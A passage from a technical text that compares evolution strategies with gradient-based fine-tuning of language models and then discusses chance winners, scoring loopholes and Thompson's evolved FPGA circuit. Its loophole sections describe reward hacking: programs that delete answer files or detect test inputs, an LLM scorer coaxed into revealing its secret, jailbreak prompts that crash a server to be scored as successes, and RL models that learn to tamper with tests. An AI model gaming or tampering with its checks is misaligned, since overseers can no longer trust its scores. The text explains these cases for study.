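*Evolution Strategies at Scale* changed that impression with a population of 30. Its main test was the Countdown number puzzle, on seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. ES used the same settings for every model, while PPO and GRPO were each tuned separately. All methods evaluated the same total number of training examples. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but never exceeded 0.5% with PPO or GRPO. In most cases, ES matched the final accuracy of PPO and GRPO with less than a fifth of the examples.

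ES was also more consistent from run to run. In a second test, which rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers, the standard deviation of the final score over four runs was 0.004 to 0.008 for ES and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code as the earlier work but a different implementation of GRPO, and got a very different result. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. The table compares the two teams' accuracies, in percent, on Countdown, where both tested the same two models. For the earlier work, it gives the better of two GRPO versions.

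| Model | Work | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |

On the Llama model, the two teams' ES results nearly agree, but GRPO's score more than doubled from the first team's runs to the second's. On the Qwen model, both methods improved, GRPO almost fourfold. Much of ES's original lead therefore seems to have come from weak GRPO runs. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the way of measuring accuracy could be responsible. They also describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO for both models, but this understates the gap on Countdown, where ES trails by 22 points with the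 Llama model.

Neither method wins consistently in other comparisons. Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks. After 300 steps, ES beat GRPO on all of them, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba and colleagues used the same amount of computation for both methods and found that GRPO usually gave more accurate single answers. The two methods now look about equally accurate for this kind of fine-tuning, and which one does better can easily depend on how carefully people tune each.

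### EGGROLL and a population of a million

Ordinary ES wastes most of a graphics processor's computing capacity. When many inputs pass through one network, the processor fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all of them. If every input goes to a different variant, each fetched weight is used in only one multiplication, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* avoids this by testing each variant on many questions, which limits how many variants it can test.

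EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues' version of ES, uses noise with a simpler structure. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix M with m rows and n columns. Instead of drawing mn independent random numbers, EGGROLL draws a matrix A with m rows and r columns and a matrix B with n rows and r columns, and sets the noise to

E = (1/√r)·ABᵀ,

where r, the rank, can be as small as 1. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 1 needs 8,192 random numbers in place of 16.8 million.

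With an input u written as a row of numbers, the output of the changed layer is

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)·(uB)Aᵀ.

The first term uses the original weights, so all variants can share them. Only the second term differs between variants, and it takes little compute. For example, if r = 1, A = (1, −2), B = (0.5, 3) and the input u is (2, 1), then uB is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4, and multiplying A by 4 gives (4, −8). Multiplying the input by the full noise matrix, whose rows are (0.5, 3) and (−1, −6), gives the same result, but the computer never has to build that matrix.

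At rank 1, each variant's noise is restricted because every row is a multiple of B. The update adds up the noise from many variants, so with enough of them it can change the matrix in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the error from using low-rank noise shrinks in proportion to 1/r, where r is the rank. In large enough networks, and with small enough noise, even the rank 1 update approaches the ordinary ES update. With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-weight models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

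They used this speed to train a small language model from random weights, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model, EGG, reads text one character at a time and has six layers of 8-bit integer weights. It relies on results being clipped to the 8-bit range, rather than on a smooth curve like σ(z) between layers. Such a network would be hard to train with backpropagation, but ES only requires running it.

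Language models are usually measured by how many bits per byte it takes to encode the text using their predictions. Blind guessing would take 8, and good language models take less than 1. With the largest population, EGG reached 3.40. A network trained by backpropagation reached 3.58, but it differed from EGG in nearly every respect. EGG is a recurrent network, while the other was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and used 32-bit numbers. The Transformer was trained with plain SGD, although people normally use Adam. Both networks processed the same amount of text per step, but the largest EGG run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

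The result shows that ES can train an integer-only language model from scratch without becoming unstable, and that extra computation can partly make up for limited data. A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. The result doesn't show that ES trains a given network better than gradient descent.

EGGROLL's results in fine-tuning are more practical. With equal running time on one GPU, it brought a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. It used less memory, so it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. With a 14-billion-weight version, GRPO did not fit in memory because of Adam's stored averages. EGGROLL raised that model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 7% to 33% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. RWKV-7 suits a method that runs many variants at once because it is recurrent and needs the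 same amount of memory for any length of text. On Qwen's Transformers, EGGROLL only matched GRPO.

### Does ES make a model forget?

Abdi and colleagues' more serious objection was that ES can make a model forget what it could already do. They trained the small Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a passage is most likely to continue. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its peak, while GRPO's stayed level. ES had also moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues blamed the forgetting on these large, widespread changes. Their evidence came from one model, one new task and one old task.

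Hoy and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They trained a model on four tasks in a row and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. ES clearly hurt performance on earlier tasks when training on each task lasted 300 steps, but performance stayed fairly stable with 100 steps.

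They explain this by the random walk that ES takes in directions that hardly affect the task. Those directions may well matter to some other task, and the score doesn't keep the weights from drifting along them. Despite this drift, when Hoy and colleagues mixed the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, all the mixtures were about as accurate as the two original models.

The laboratory behind *Evolution Strategies at Scale* replied in May. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found that lost abilities often come back. In one Countdown run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps but was back at its original level by the end. Training with GRPO on ProofWriter, a logic task, also lowered accuracy on GSM8K considerably. Across all settings, the median change on old tasks was still worse for ES, at −2.5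 points compared with +0.3 for GRPO.

If a random walk causes the forgetting, a larger population should reduce it, because the noise averages out better. The results in the table match this prediction. Each row gives the change in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Population | Countdown | Six other tasks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

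A step with 128 variants takes about four times as much computation as one with 30. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values during training. They report that it gives about the same benefit as a large population with much less computation.

Ba and colleagues think instead that Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted because it trained on only 200 examples. In their own runs, on larger training sets, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but mostly preserved performance on other tasks. They could also undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, and keep most of the improvement. How far the weights move is therefore a poor measure of how much performance on other tasks is lost. But overfitting can't fully explain the loss, because Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on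 200 examples and nearly eliminated the average loss by enlarging the population.

"Catastrophic" seems too strong for what ES does to a model, but the extra drift with 30 variants looks real. Anyone using ES on a model that has to keep its other abilities should test them during the run, and stop early or use more variants if they decline.

### One good answer or many different ones

Besides accuracy on a single try, we can compare success over many tries. If a computer can check answers, as it can for many programs and some proofs, a model may generate a hundred answers to a problem, and only one needs to be right. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

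*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning was usually better when a model gave a single answer. For models trained on GSM8K, the two methods were typically level with two tries per problem, and ES was ahead with more. With enough tries, several of the original models also overtook their versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by ES.

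Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that a 7-billion-weight model gained or lost the ability to solve through training. Across three sets of mathematics problems, ES gained 84 and lost 24, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of the problems lost to reinforcement learning, the model now gave almost the same wrong answer every time, so more tries can't help much.

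The likely reason is that GRPO and similar methods can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Common ways of solving a problem get rewarded repeatedly, while a rare one that also works may never come up and gradually loses probability. ES rewards a whole set of weights, so it doesn't directly push probability onto particular answers.

Hayes and colleagues work in the laboratory that produced *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, and for the harder problems they compared ES with models that other people had trained and released. Ba and colleagues, who work elsewhere, trained three models on GSM8K with both methods, using the same amount of computation for each. Their results, in percent and averaged over the three models and six tasks, show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

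| Training | One try | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 50.3 | 79.5 |
| ES | 49.0 | 81.5 |

The differences are only a point or two, and for the largest of the three models ES slightly lowered single-try accuracy. Ba and colleagues also split the training between the two methods. On hard mathematics problems, ES followed by GRPO kept most of GRPO's accuracy and solved more problems in 32 tries than either method alone. On the easier set-up, the same order did not have this benefit.

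### Training a model to know what it knows

Some goals depend on several outputs at once. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, wanted a model to report correctly whether it knows the answer to a trivia question. They asked each question twice, in separate conversations, first for the answer and then only for whether the model knew it. The model got one point for a correct answer and one for a correct report, meaning "yes" if its answer was right and "no" if it was wrong. Without the point for correct answers, a model could earn a perfect score by answering every question wrong and always reporting "no".

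ES needs no special arrangement to handle this score. Each variant answers both versions of every question, the computer adds up the points, and the total determines how much that variant's noise counts. Backpropagation has no path from the report back to the answer, because they come from separate runs of the model. Park and colleagues use ES for this reason. Gradient methods can work around the problem, for example by recording which questions the model gets right and then training it to say "yes" to those, but the record goes out of date as training changes what the model knows.

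To measure success, they use

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said "yes", F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" to everything gets no credit, because H and F rise together. Random reports give 0, and Park and colleagues regard 1 as moderate.

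Before training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. After training, it said "yes" to about 71% and 31%, for a d′ of 1.02. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%. In four other open models, d′ rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to about 0.9. Three commercial models, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.68 without special training on this task. The improvement from training also carried over to other sets of questions and to languages not included in the training.

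### Which method to try first

| Situation | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples and a smooth loss | Gradient descent | An exact gradient costs about as much as three trials |
| A large network with random weights | Gradient descent | ES needs huge populations and far more computation |
| A pretrained model and a right-or-wrong score | Either | Accuracy is similar, and tuning matters more than the method |
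| A pretrained model that must keep its other abilities | GRPO, or ES with a larger population | ES drifts more when it has only about 30 variants |
| Many tries at each problem, with a way to check them | ES, possibly followed by GRPO | GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers |
| Only enough memory to run the model | ES | It stores no activations, gradients or running averages |
| Integer-only networks or parts without a slope | ES | It only has to run the system and score it |
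| A score that combines separate outputs | ES | It needs only the total |
| Programs, rules or wiring that change in jumps | An evolutionary algorithm | There is no small change for a gradient to describe |

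## What a score selects for: chance winners and loopholes

Selection favours any variant with a high score, whatever the reason. The variant may have the ability the score was meant to measure, it may have been lucky with the examples, or it may score well without the ability because of a flaw in the scoring. Using more examples and a held-out set guards fairly well against luck, but often not against flaws in the scoring, because the held-out examples usually have the same flaws.

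### How lucky the winner is

Take N classifiers that all have the same true accuracy p, and score each on n examples. Chance alone spreads their scores around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If their errors are independent, the best score exceeds p by about

m(N) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

on average, where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same rule for an auction of an item that is worth the same to every bidder. The highest bidder is then simply the one whose estimate is furthest above the true value, which economists call the winner's curse.

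RandOpt, which adds random noise to pretrained weights, scored 5,000 variants on 200 examples. If every variant's true accuracy were 50%, the standard deviation of their scores would be √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Since m(5,000) is about 3.7, the best variant would score about 63%, which is 13 points too high. The 50 variants that RandOpt keeps would score about 9 points too high on average.

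People often approximate m(N) as √(2 ln N), which gives 4.1 here and an excess of 14.6 points. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation works only for large N. For four variants it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03.

The table shows the winner's excess in percentage points when the true accuracy is 50%.

| Variants | 200 examples | 20,000 examples |
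|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 1.7 |

The number of examples matters much more than the number of variants, but the variants are easy to undercount. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this kind of overfitting, counts every measurement of a network during its training as another opportunity to score well by chance. So a hundred training runs with fifty measurements each give 5,000 opportunities, though these are far from independent.

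The excess is smaller when the errors in the scores are correlated. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same examples, so an unusually easy set of examples raises all their scores without affecting which one wins. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the 13-point excess falls to 5.8 points.

Some variants may also be better than others. If their true accuracies vary as much as the chance errors do, and the errors are again independent, the top scorer among 5,000 variants scores about 18 points above the average variant. About half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy, and the rest is chance. In Dufour and colleagues' tests of RandOpt on Countdown, hardly any of the top variants' lead was real.

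### When a search reuses its examples

An evolutionary search selects many times, usually on the same examples, and builds each generation on earlier winners. Hu and Tang measured the effect in a search where Qwen language models with fixed weights repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task. Each generation had four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. At the end, the score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out examples by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

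Sometimes all the apparent progress was false. One experiment used a newer Qwen model, started from an instruction that already worked well, and selected on 16 examples. Selection scores rose by 12.5 points on TREC, the question-sorting task, and by 14.1 points on a similar task with bank customers' queries. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. These are averages over only four runs, but Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, a published tool for evolving instructions. When GEPA started from a good program and used 16 selection examples, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

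Scoring each generation on fresh examples prevents a variant from surviving round after round because of one lucky score. The AmoebaNet search got similar protection by removing its oldest networks. But luck still affects which variants are selected in each round. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposed change is equally harmful, a search on fresh examples gets steadily worse while every change it accepts looks like an improvement. Reusing examples may limit this decline somewhat, because later variants have to beat the current one's lucky score. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried fresh examples, the final result was no better than with reused ones.

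A held-out set shows how much real progress a search has made, though it doesn't prevent bad choices. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias from Hu and Tang's estimates of progress. Individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred examples.

The search must not use the held-out examples at all. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for rules about when to rent cheap but unreliable cloud computers. The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, and the final reported average covers the full set, apparently including that 30%. Any overfitting to those workloads would therefore raise the average, though by less than if the search had used the full set.

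Repeated use of a test set can inflate scores more than the formula for a single winner suggests. Suppose someone scores 200 coin-tossing classifiers on 200 test pictures, reverses all the answers of any that score below half, and combines them by majority vote. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combination scores about 79% on the test set, compared with about 60% for the best single classifier, but still only 50% on new pictures. This can happen without anyone seeing a label, because the 200 scores contain enough information about the labels. One defence is to limit what each test reveals, for instance by reporting a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best.

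Chance also affects searches over programs that train classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Error on the selection data dropped sharply early in the search, but they believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting weights happened to score well. They reduced the problem by training each design from several random starts.

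The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the original design and the estimated best possible performance. The improvement was smaller on the test data than on the selection data, but luck may not explain all of the difference, because the test data also included kinds of prompt that the selection data did not.

### Loopholes that more data would not reveal

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of searches that produced something other than what people wanted. In one, networks were supposed to learn which items were edible and which poisonous. Each network encountered the same items several times and received a reward or punishment when it ate one. The researchers changed which items were poisonous every generation, so a network could not inherit the answers and had to learn them during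 its life.

The search produced networks that scored very well but had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that they had always presented food and poison alternately. A network could score well by eating after a punishment and refusing after a reward, without recognising any item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem. A larger set of examples or a held-out set of new items would not have helped if the order still alternated.

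Other loopholes were in the scoring program itself. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving its code, had to fix a program that sorted lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed. In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing.

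Charles Ofria bred self-copying programs and tried to block any mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs sped up anyway, because Ofria always used the same test inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so many of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied in their normal environment.

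Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Loopholes in program search with language models

Searches in which language models write the variants have produced many similar cases. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for choosing which parts of a long prompt a language model should keep in memory. The score measured how well the model answered after discarding the rest. One mutation removed the short piece of code that limited the selection, so the program kept everything and got an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues then changed the scoring program to check the size of the selection first and reject any output with the wrong size.

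A case in mathematics closely resembles the example of alternating food and poison. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function that measures how complicated a geometric object still is. The function's value had to fall as a step-by-step procedure simplified the object. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve produced functions that used signs of how far the procedure had got, such as the number of new pieces it had added. Such a function can fall as required without measuring complexity.

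Sometimes the weak point is a language model inside the scoring program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) had AlphaEvolve write programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. A program could ask simple questions of a language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Each evaluation needed hundreds of answers, so the team used a very cheap model, and certain questions made it state the function. The best programs became good at quickly getting it to do this. The team then restricted the model's answers to "yes" and "no", which closed the loophole, but many of the answers were wrong.

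Kramár and colleagues ran into a cruder problem when they used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes. Counting them as failures mostly fixed the problem.

These problems seem to be common. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and calls exploits of the scoring program "a frequent failure pattern", though it gives no count. One program created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each experiment, an AI reviewer checked for known loopholes and caught many, but others appeared during the search. The mathematicians found these mostly by looking at the constructions and pictures of them, since the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

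Finding exploits early helps, because a program that uses one gets a high score, which makes it a likely parent, and its descendants can take over the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads the code of every program that passes the tests. If the agent judges that a program exploits the scoring, the program can't become a parent. This agent is effectively part of the score, so selection will favour any exploits it misses. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with short runs and tracking other measures that the search doesn't try to improve. If the score rises and these measures don't, something is probably wrong.

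### Gradient descent takes shortcuts too

Other kinds of optimisation produce such surprises too. Jeff Clune called them a property of optimisation in general in a 2018 interview on the podcast Software Engineering Daily. He and Joel Lehman later helped write *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection. It has 26 cases from across machine learning, many involving reinforcement learning or large language models.

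A 2018 study of chest X-rays by John Zech and colleagues provides a well-measured example of a loophole for classifiers. They used gradient descent to train a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so knowing an X-ray's source helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. Networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays. The score was the chance that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. On held-out X-rays from the same two systems, the network scored 0.931, while sorting by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861. At a third hospital system, the network's score fell to 0.815. When the team resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, this drop disappeared.

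Gradient descent takes such shortcuts for much the same reason as selection. Suppose a classifier has to predict a label of +1 or −1 from two features that also take those values. The first feature matches the label in all the training examples, and the second in 90% of them. If a classifier like the smooth unit for bees and threes starts with both weights at zero, its loss per example falls at a rate of 0.5 as the first weight rises and 0.4 as the second does. Gradient descent therefore raises the first weight faster. Selection between two classifiers that each use one feature would also favour the first, because it is 100% accurate and the other is 90% accurate. Neither result depends on whether the first feature shows the state of the lungs or the hospital that took the X-ray.

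Backpropagation and selection differ in which flaws they can exploit. When backpropagation trains a classifier on labelled pictures, it calculates how the loss changes with the weights while the pictures and labels stay fixed. It can exploit patterns in the data, but no gradient leads towards deleting the answer files or crashing the server. Selection doesn't need a gradient, so it can favour a variant that improves its score by any means, including these.

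This matters mainly when the variants can do more than give an answer. An evolved network that only outputs labels has no more access to the scoring program than one trained by gradient descent, and the networks in the food experiment exploited only a pattern in the data. A model trained by reinforcement learning can exploit the scoring program even though its training uses gradients, because the gradient makes rewarded outputs more likely without passing through the program that gives the reward. If the model writes code that tampers with the tests and gets a high reward, training makes it more likely to write such code again.

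With physical hardware, even the surroundings can affect the score. For example, a circuit that was evolved to tell two tones apart came to depend on its particular chip and on the temperature.

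## An evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used selection to design an electronic circuit, testing every variant on a real chip instead of in a simulation. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the experiment in detail. The circuit is a small classifier that receives a tone of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and should output 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search found a circuit that does this with very few parts. Thompson at first had no idea how it worked, and one part of the mechanism was still unknown after a long study in 1999.

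### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216 field-programmable gate array (FPGA). A computer can change an FPGA's circuitry by writing bits into the chip's memory. The XC6216 has 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and some functions of three. It takes its inputs from the four cells next to it and can send each of them either its own result or a signal that arrived from another side.

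Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so a variant was a string of 1,800 bits, and there were about 10⁵⁴² possible variants. Each wire inside the chip carries signals in only one direction, so no setting can join two outputs and damage the chip. Every string of bits was therefore valid, as in Friedberg's simulated computer.

Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. With a clock, a circuit could easily have told the tones apart by counting the ticks in each cycle, which would be ten times as many at 1 kHz as at 10 kHz. The chip's cells are far too fast to help in any obvious way. Each responds within 5 nanoseconds, so a signal would take at most half a microsecond to pass through all 100 in turn. The tones were square waves, which are high for half of each cycle, or 50 microseconds at 10 kHz and 500 microseconds at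 1 kHz.

A ring of cells can act as a simple clock if their outputs change every time a signal goes round. But Davidson (1997) reports in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a New Scientist article about the work, that Thompson thought such a ring would need far more than 100 cells. Many people thought the task was impossible.

### Scoring a circuit by its average voltage

The search started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it copied the best one unchanged and made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. On average, the best string had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover with a single cut had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped 2.7 of the 1,800 bits on average.

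To score a variant, the computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second tones with no gaps between them, five at each frequency. It shuffled their order every time, so a circuit could not score well by simply alternating its answers. During each tone, an integrator (an electronic component that adds up a voltage over time) measured the circuit's output. Write iₜ for its reading at the end of tone t, S₁ for the five tones at 1 kHz and S₁₀ for the five at 10 kHz. The score was

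(1/10) · | k₁ Σ iₜ − k₂ Σ iₜ |,

where the first sum runs over S₁ and the second over S₁₀, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output is very different for the two tones. Because of the vertical bars, which mean the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gives the higher output. This gives the search more solutions to find.

The constants correct a small flaw in the measurement. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator's readings were about 0.7% higher at 1 kHz than at the other frequency. Without the correction, copying the input earned a small score, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Thompson measured the difference and chose constants that cancelled it.

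Earlier attempts had scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, and they failed. The integrator could also detect small changes in the average voltage, so slight improvements raised the score, as they do when a table of answers gets a point for each correct one.

Each test took five seconds. The main run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing the circuits.

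### From a constant output to a clean one

Thompson kept an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, attached to the output throughout the run. The table describes the best circuit at various points.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple whenever it is high |
| 320 | Much the same, with occasional dips to 0 volts |
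| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, but still a copy of the input at 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy at 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz and mostly low at 10 kHz, with irregular waves |
| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz and high at 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both tones, with no spikes |

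The first winner could not tell the tones apart and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. Progress was uneven. Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, a rough response to both tones replaced a nearly perfect response to one. Some time before generation 2,800, the high and low outputs for the two tones swapped, which the score allowed. After generation 4,100, Thompson saw no further change in the best circuit's behaviour.

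The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip's logic can switch, so the voltage wavered a little below its normal high level. The chip's makers intended each gate to be fully on or fully off, but a gate consists of a few transistors that amplify strongly and can also take values in between. Digital designers follow rules that keep these values from mattering. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the score depended only on the output voltage, so selection could favour any behaviour of the transistors.

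The 50 strings had become closely related before the scores began to rise, so mutation probably did most of the work.

According to Davidson, Thompson could continue the search fairly easily until a circuit told the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart.

### Finding the cells that matter

The final circuit had many feedback loops and no obvious division into parts. Thompson first traced every path a signal could take to the output and removed the cells and wires that were not on any of them. About half remained.

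The next step was to clamp cells, which means fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. A program did this by trial and error:

```
repeat:
    choose a cell at random
    fix its output at 0 or 1, chosen at random
    score the circuit again
    if the score has fallen, release the cell
```

These tests lasted longer than those in the original search, so they could detect smaller losses, though they still missed some. Clamping any one of several cells in the top left corner made too little difference to measure, but the loss was quite noticeable once the program had clamped them all. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp to look for occasional spikes.

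The circuit needed 32 cells, the total given in Thompson's paper. Popular accounts often give the number as 37, probably because Davidson's article counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no connection to the rest.

The unconnected cells had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Davidson writes that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them, which somewhat overstates the effect. Clamping one of those in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping one cell at the bottom right did have a severe effect. No other cell used its result, but two signals that the circuit needed passed through it to other cells. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current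 in one wire disturbs another nearby.

The circuit may have so few working cells because variants in searches like this one tend to become less sensitive to mutation, for much the same reason that evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing. With only 32 working cells, on average less than one of the 2.7 mutations in each copy would fall in a working cell.

### Other frequencies, heat and another part of the chip

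The search had used only two frequencies, but the circuit also classified others sensibly. Thompson tested it on tones from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz. At the chip's usual temperature of about 31 °C, the output stayed at 5 volts for everything above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for everything below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly between the two voltages and spent more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The circuit therefore generalised modestly, with a wide margin around the two original tones.

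Temperature moved these boundaries. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. When it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature.

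The chip's temperature varied by about 5 °C in either direction during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range and failed gradually outside it. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, though those conditions were not very narrow. The limited range is still a serious weakness in a practical device. Davidson notes that ordinary microprocessors typically work from −20 °C to 80 °C.

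Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the cells had the same design but slightly different physical properties. The variant that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. At five seconds a test, those generations take about seven hours, compared with weeks for the original search. When Thompson moved the new population back to the first region, the best variant again got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

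The circuit depended only slightly on its exact piece of silicon, and a few small changes could adapt it to another piece. The variety left in the population helped, because the second-best variant in one place could be the best in another. The circuit also performed worse in later tests on another chip of the same model than on the original.

Thompson proposed to solve both problems by changing how variants were scored. The search would test every variant on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and only variants that worked on all of them would score well. The chips could run at the same time, so each test would take no longer. He later set up a controlled environment for such tests and named it the Evolvatron.

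### How the circuit measures a pulse

"I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson told Davidson in 1997. His best guess was that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the input that interfered with the original. In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much closer study that ruled this out.

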